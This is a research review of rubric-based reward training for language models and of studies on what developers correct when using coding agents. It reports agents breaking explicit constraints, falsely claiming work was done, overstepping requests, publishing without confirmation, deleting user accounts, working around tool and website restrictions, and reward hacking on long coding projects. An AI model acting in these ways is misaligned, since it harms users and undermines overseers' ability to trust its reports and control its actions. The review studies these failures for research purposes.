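Better judges and longer lists of criteria won't help if some kinds of quality can't be listed. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) raises this objection about marking students' work. In notes for a talk on the same theme, Sadler argues that analytic judgment, which sets criteria in advance, often produces unsound verdicts. He contrasts it with holistic judgment, which reaches an overall verdict and then explains it. The blog post *Problems with grading rubrics for complex assignments* explains that his concern is with "divergent" tasks, where very different responses can all be excellent. Planning a family holiday is such a task.

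Zou and Xu (2026) state the objection mathematically for creative writing in *Creative Quality Alignment*. A character's psychology affects the plot, which affects the tone, and a weighted sum omits these interactions. In a related theoretical paper, *Calibrated Surprise* (2026), they argue that categories such as plot and character are labels for explaining a judgment afterwards.

For the family's trip, a hotel by the airport is a good choice if the flight lands at eleven at night and a poor one if it lands at noon. In a rubric that scores the flight and the hotel separately, the airport hotel changes the score by the same amount in both cases, so no choice of weights gets both right. The family could add a criterion for the combination, but 20 features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody would write a criterion for each.

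This is a strong argument against simple checklists, but a rubric can include the few combinations that matter most, and a judge that reads the whole rubric before giving one score can consider others. Zou and Xu trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 100 expert explanations and found that it became more sensitive to literary constraints, as measured by the probabilities it gave to text. Their experiment doesn't settle the matter, because they had no readers rate the model's writing and didn't compare it with a model trained on rubrics.

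Evidence from essay marking gives the objection some support. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) measures how consistently readers applied a Korean writing rubric. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.82 for the total score, but only 0.41 for creativity and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Nearly every essay by a language model scored close to the maximum on two formal criteria, which accounted for 45% of those essays' lead over the students' essays. A total score can therefore look reliable even when readers disagree about the qualities that are hardest to define.

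### Changing or repairing the list

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All attempts at the same question are scored on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. A habit such as ending every answer with a summary then earns credit only some of the time. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure quality. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 on difficult medical ones.

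Dropout mainly slows the decline. Ordinary training reached 67.5 on the science questions before its score fell, so stopping then would have given a model ten points better than the late average with dropout. But the developer could not tell when to stop from the weak judge's score, which keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to detect the peak without a stronger judge. They have the model write answers $y$ while it can see the rubric $C$, then measure how probable it finds the same answers without the rubric:

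$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big],$$

averaged over tokens. This number is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write, unprompted, what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score.

Dropout works less well when several criteria are nearly the same. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved results further at every model size. But dropout can't add a missing criterion, and on average it leaves the criteria's relative weights unchanged.

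*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) tries to find missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but has a serious fault. If a second model confirms the fault, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. For the family, the first model might write a plan that satisfies the rubric but leaves the toddler without a meal for nine hours.

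Rubrics repaired this way picked the better answer 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the request and 74.0% for the best alternative. The repaired rubrics had hardly any extra criteria. Models trained on them had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a point or less. The method finds only faults that a language model can detect, so it would miss the grandparent's unstated dislike of buses.

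Other researchers add criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new ones by comparing the model's answers and reports gains of up to eight points over human-written rubrics alone. *RARE* (2026), which changes its rubrics while training a model to write video scripts, is one of the few studies here that used human raters. Five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts. Their majority vote favoured the model trained with changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the one trained with fixed rubrics in 13.

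### Requiring criteria together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

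Suppose the family's accessibility group covers the hotel, the route from the station and the museums. If a planner gets the route right 50% of the time and the museums right 20% of the time, with independent errors, choosing a step-free hotel earns an average of 10% of the group's weight. If it gets both right 90% of the time each, the same choice earns 81%. Meeting an easy criterion therefore earns little unless the planner usually meets the others too. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit if the plan triggers it.

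The researchers also tested simpler changes with the wording of the criteria left intact. Both scores are out of 100.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
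| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Strict requirements don't seem essential, because one overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group. These methods all avoid scoring every criterion separately and adding up the results.

All of them remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. Regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics omit important faults could account for much of the rest. A model trained only to imitate example answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness and slightly higher than ProRubric on HealthBench, but it lost more than five points on each of two knowledge tests. Developers with good example answers may have little to gain from rubric training on questions like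 these.

### Adding an overall preference

Xia and colleagues tried two remedies. The milder one stops large groups of criteria from dominating the total. For example, a plan might be judged on ten equally weighted criteria, eight for sights and two for rest. A plan that meets only the eight sights criteria scores 8 and beats one that meets five for sights and both for rest, which scores 7. The two plans tie if each group's scores are put on a common scale and the groups are then averaged. This method raised the late-training average on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, from 67.4 to 72.5. Averaging the groups without rescaling them lowered it to 64.8.

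The other remedy brings back a conventional reward model trained on people's choices. The researchers predict its score from the rubric's scores and keep only the part that the rubric doesn't explain. If the predicted score for an answer is 1.5 and the reward model gives it 2, they keep 0.5. Training can then reward qualities that the rubric omits without counting the listed ones twice.

A model trained with this combination scored 79.6 on Arena-Hard. Training with the conventional reward model alone produced a score of 77.1, so adding the written criteria gained only 2.5 points. The rubric alone produced a score almost ten points lower than the reward model alone. Arena-Hard tests general chat, where good reward models already exist. Xia and colleagues had no suitable reward model for medicine or science, so they didn't try the combination there.

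Combining the two signals is also the most direct reply to the objection about creative work. *RLMR* (2025) trains a writing model with a reward model built from 200,000 human-labelled comparisons, and separately checks the user's explicit constraints. *RLMR* argues that writing that meets only some of its constraints has failed, so the check is all-or-nothing. The family could divide the work the same way, with a program checking the budget and a reward model judging whether the days fit together. That reward model would still need comparisons from people who can recognise a good trip from a written plan.

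### Single answers and long tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single answers to medical, scientific or chat questions. The weighted sum is also common in longer tasks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses it to train agents that write research reports, with additional rewards for citations and searching. Shao and colleagues ran the closest test of a remedy on such work by training DR Tulu, a research agent, with changing rubrics.

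*LongTraceRL* (2026) tests a rule, on questions about long documents, that gives credit for meeting the rubric only if the final answer is correct. When wrong answers also received that credit, the average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, even though the combined training reward went up. A holiday plan has no correct answer, but a developer could similarly withhold credit for pleasant extras from any plan that exceeds the budget.

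The problem may also get worse as tasks get longer. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking in coding projects as a gap in percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000, though stronger models generally had smaller gaps. These agents weren't trained on rubrics, so the result doesn't show how fast a rubric would fail. But the paper attributes the trend to the growing number of interactions between a project's parts, and the parts of a travel plan also interact.

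## Which preferences go unmet in real use

Researchers who favour comparisons, rubrics, questions or results have different ideas about what agents lack. One way to check these ideas is to look at what people correct when they use an agent for their own work. Almost all the public evidence comes from programmers, because their tools save whole conversations, their projects record which code they kept, and some programmers publish both. Families don't publish similar records of planning holidays, so this evidence applies only indirectly to the trip for four.

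### What programmers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Of these sessions, 14,789 came from public projects whose developers had exported their chats with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from a collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). In about three-fifths of the sessions, the agent worked inside a code editor. In the rest, it ran from a command line, where people tend to give the agent bigger tasks.

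The researchers counted a failure only if the developer later corrected the agent or objected. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 such episodes, with quotations as evidence. A second pass discarded nearly half of them, some because GPT-5.4 had flagged something the developer never complained about, and others because the log didn't contain enough evidence. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode, and its labels matched the experts' 84% of the time for the kind of failure, but only 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage.

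An episode can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a developer's constraint | 38.3% | Turned a small database edit into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when asked for pagination |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared ten out of ten tasks complete just before the feature failed |
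| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong answer |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the current files |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the shape of the slides when asked why one was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | Used one shell's syntax in another |

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse, and in most of them the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do, for example by publishing a release without confirmation.

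The logs show a resolution for only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers watching closely. That may well be true, but their definition almost guarantees this result because it excludes mistakes that the agent fixes before anyone complains.

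Failures became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. Agents didn't necessarily break more rules than before, but the shift suggests that they have improved faster at writing correct code than at following instructions about how to write it.

Complaints inside one company looked different. The Qwen team reports in *The Verification Horizon* that 56.6% of its engineers' negative replies concerned execution errors and 21.1% concerned misunderstandings. The difference may be partly due to labeling, because the six kinds of fault the team scores in its agent evaluations don't include breaking a stated rule. The team may have counted such complaints as execution errors.

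### How often they push back, and what they keep

Baumann and colleagues collect their sessions through Entire.io, a tool that logs conversations with coding agents and links them to the code the developer commits. Developers choose to install it and make their logs public. The first release came out in April 2026. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with 229,000 user messages.

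The most common specific request, at 18.2% of messages, was to explain existing code or behaviour, followed by managing versions of the project (12.6%), writing new code (12.1%) and fixing bugs (12.1%). Nearly a third of messages fitted none of the researchers' categories.

In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users pushed back in about 46% of their messages. The figure was 50.2% with interruptions included. The agent asked a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

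Much of this pushback was not about mistakes. The researchers also counted changes of mind as corrections, such as "actually, let's do X instead", and a developer who says that may have wanted what the agent produced until they saw it. The labels also came from a small model, which matched experts' judgments of whether a message was pushback only 79% of the time. For overall success, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100, although sessions that users abandoned entirely would usually be missing from the data.

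Estimates of how often people object depend heavily on what researchers count. On the command line, Tang and colleagues found about five episodes of objection per hundred user messages, and the Qwen team classed 20% of replies as negative. Tang and colleagues required quoted evidence and could group several complaints into one episode. The Qwen team told its labelling model to choose "neutral" when in doubt. A developer who trained an agent to avoid everything that Baumann and colleagues call pushback would penalise it for some good work.

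In the September data, users kept 59.4% of the code that agents wrote, up from 44.3% in the April release. Users deleted about 30% before saving, and agents rewrote most of the other code that wasn't kept. The increase may reflect better agents, but the September data also covers three times as many projects and a different mix of agents. Users who let the agent write nearly all the code kept slightly more of it, at 65.0%, perhaps because they checked less of it. The code saved in those sessions introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line as code from sessions where the user and agent wrote it together. A user's decision to keep code is therefore an imperfect sign that the code is good.

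### Which kind of training would have helped

Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the broken constraints, or about 28% of all episodes, to agents not following instructions they had clearly received. Agents asked for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval developers had required. Asking more questions wouldn't have helped, because the agent already had the answer. These episodes are the strongest evidence in the data for written criteria, since the developer had in effect supplied the criterion and a judge only needed to check whether the agent met it.

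Training on whether the code works won't necessarily fix this. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour correct code and finished tasks over following constraints, which is harder to measure. They can't test that explanation with their logs, but the PPP experiments support it, since training on task success alone made agents worse at following users' interaction preferences.

The category also includes some unstated rules. In the most alarming example, an agent repeatedly changed a login system's settings in ways that deleted, or would have deleted, existing user accounts. The researchers say the agent should have inferred the rule once the data loss became visible. A rubric written from the opening request might well have missed that rule.

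Unstated conventions are the hardest group to measure. Tang and colleagues limited their study to instructions and intentions because they thought chat logs couldn't provide reliable evidence of other preferences. A programmer who dislikes the agent's variable names may change them without comment. Records of which code survives, like those used to train the OpenHands critic, would show the change but not the reason for it. The programmer might have renamed the variables to match the rest of the project, in which case the agent could have learned the convention by reading a few more files.

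Questions would help most when the agent guesses wrong about intent. In 44% of these episodes, or about 12% of the total, the agent misread the developer because the request left something out. Answering "numbered pages or endless scrolling?" would have taken the developer a few seconds. The 12% is lower than one might expect from the benchmarks of latent and constructed preferences, which hide preferences on purpose and so make missing information the main difficulty. Programmers often state their preferences in detail, and the most common type of user in SWE-chat was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and precise demands.

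Users also seem to correct agents when they see a plan. Presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of Claude Code's tool calls, but it was the last action before 14.7% of user interruptions. This is consistent with the idea that people notice what they want when they see a proposal. But presenting a plan is also when the agent gives users something to read, so the figure doesn't show that their preferences were new.

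False reports occurred in 22.6% of episodes, and detecting them requires evidence about results. A developer who reads "all tests pass" has no reason to object until they run the program. Hindsight feedback exposed the same problem in the shopping study. The developer usually discovers the false report by the next message, but the family would not discover a false claim about the hotel's lift until they arrived.

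### Actions that nobody asked for

Agents also do more than they were asked to do. In the slide example, the developer asked why one slide was in landscape format. The agent treated landscape as a mistake and changed the whole presentation, although the developer wanted landscape. Developers fixed this kind of failure themselves more often than any other kind, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to put back.

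People can resent an agent for exceeding its authority even when the result is fine. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which users often regretted delegating a task when the agent had overstepped in this way, although they rated the output as successful. A reward based only on the output would reinforce this behavior. Feedback on individual steps could correct it, as could a rule requiring the agent to get permission before certain actions.

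Command-line agents have more opportunities to cause damage outside the project, because they can publish websites and change outside services. Of the damage they caused, 7.8% affected something outside the project, compared with 1.6% for agents in code editors. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on websites and on its own tools, with minimal real-world impact.

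Logs probably undercount the worst of these actions. Mittal and colleagues used 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to list 23 ways in which agents depart from users' expectations, then asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures participants considered most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. Participants were judging described scenarios, so the study did not test what people detect. But if the participants are right, a dataset that contains only failures someone complained about will make agents look safer than they are, and training on those complaints will mostly teach agents to avoid the more visible faults.

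### How far preferences are personal

If developers keep correcting the same things, an agent could learn each person's habits. Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions had a failure when the previous session in the same project had one, compared with 34% when it did not. This could mean that developers have to repeat themselves, or only that some projects are harder than others.

*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) tested personalized skills on 206 sessions from 13 developers in SWE-chat. A skill is a text file of instructions that the agent reads before it starts. To personalize one, a program first listed signs of the developer's habits from about 80% of their sessions. A language model then revised the list, keeping a rule only if at least two messages from different sessions supported it. One such rule might be that the developer prefers small,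 local changes to broad rewrites.

The researchers replayed the remaining sessions with a new agent and with a language model in the developer's role. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the results out of 100. They repeated the procedure with five random divisions of the data, giving 210 replays per condition.

| What the agent read first | Average score | Replays in which the simulated developer had to follow up |
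|---|---|---|
| No skill | 65.3 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own skill | 67.6 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's skill | 67.8 | 27.6% |
| One general skill from all 13 developers | 68.4 | 30.0% |

This general skill performed best in the experiment, although the paper's abstract describes "task-specific" skills as the most effective overall. It was the only one of the three skills to beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, and it worked equally well when the researchers left out the target developer's own sessions. Another developer's skill did as well as the target developer's own. None of the skills reduced the need for follow-up messages, although reducing it was one of the main reasons to personalise the agent.

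The general skill's 0.7-point lead over the personal one could easily be due to chance. With other combinations of models, personal skills raised the average score in six of eight tests, but only one of the eight differences was significant. If the tests were independent and skills had no effect, the chance of at least one significant difference would still be about one in three.

Personal skills did better when the developer had done similar work before. On the 12 test tasks with at least six related past sessions, personal skills scored 10.2 points above no skill, 8.9 above another developer's skill and 5.7 above the general skill. With fewer related sessions, the general skill did better. This analysis used 42 tasks from a single split of the data, so it is only suggestive. Someone with six similar sessions has also left more information about the work itself, and the experiment can't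 separate the benefit of knowing the person from that of knowing the task.

Two annotators checked claims in the personal skills and found at least weak support for about 87% of them in the developers' own sessions. The test may have been poor at rewarding the agent for following the skills. The simulated developer knew only what the real one had asked for in the session being replayed. If the original agent made a small, tidy change, the real developer had no reason to mention that they hate sprawling ones, so the simulated developer wouldn't object when a new agent made one. Doubts about how realistic simulated users are therefore matter particularly here, where the aim is to reproduce one person's tastes.

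The result supports giving the family advice that suits most people in their position first, such as leaving time for a toddler's nap, and adding personal preferences as evidence of them accumulates. A household that plans one big trip a year would take six years to provide six related sessions.

### Outside programming

No comparable public record from 2026 seems to show what people correct when they use personal assistants, travel planners or office agents. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities about agents for research, writing and administrative work, but the ones they found were mostly inactive and had fewer than 100 members. The three months of live use reported for DiDi's travel agent come closest, but annotators graded those itineraries, and their grades don't show what the travellers would have changed.

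Some smaller studies suggest that similar problems arise outside coding. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants watched an agent use websites and stepped in when they wanted to. Some asked it to buy toothpaste and didn't mention a brand until they saw it choosing the wrong one. Others had to repeat a requirement, such as that the shoes cost less than $100. Both problems also happen in coding, but participants in the study watched each step, which few people would do for an ordinary purchase.

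*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated office. The agents edited or published colleagues' work without permission, relied on summaries instead of asking the person who knew the answer, and steered people who should have been left to decide for themselves. Office work involves more people than most coding sessions, and the person who gave the instruction may be satisfied with an action that a colleague would object to. The family has the same problem if one adult approves a plan that the grandparent never saw.

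Remembering past conversations creates another risk for personal assistants. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tests whether agents distinguish between what a user agreed to and what the assistant only suggested. In one case, the assistant had recommended audiobooks read by their authors, and the user never took up the suggestion. All four agents tested still followed it as though it were the user's preference. In another, an assistant had suggested booking campsites automatically whenever a place became available. When the agents' memory contained only that suggestion, all three made a booking that required a non-refundable $95 deposit.
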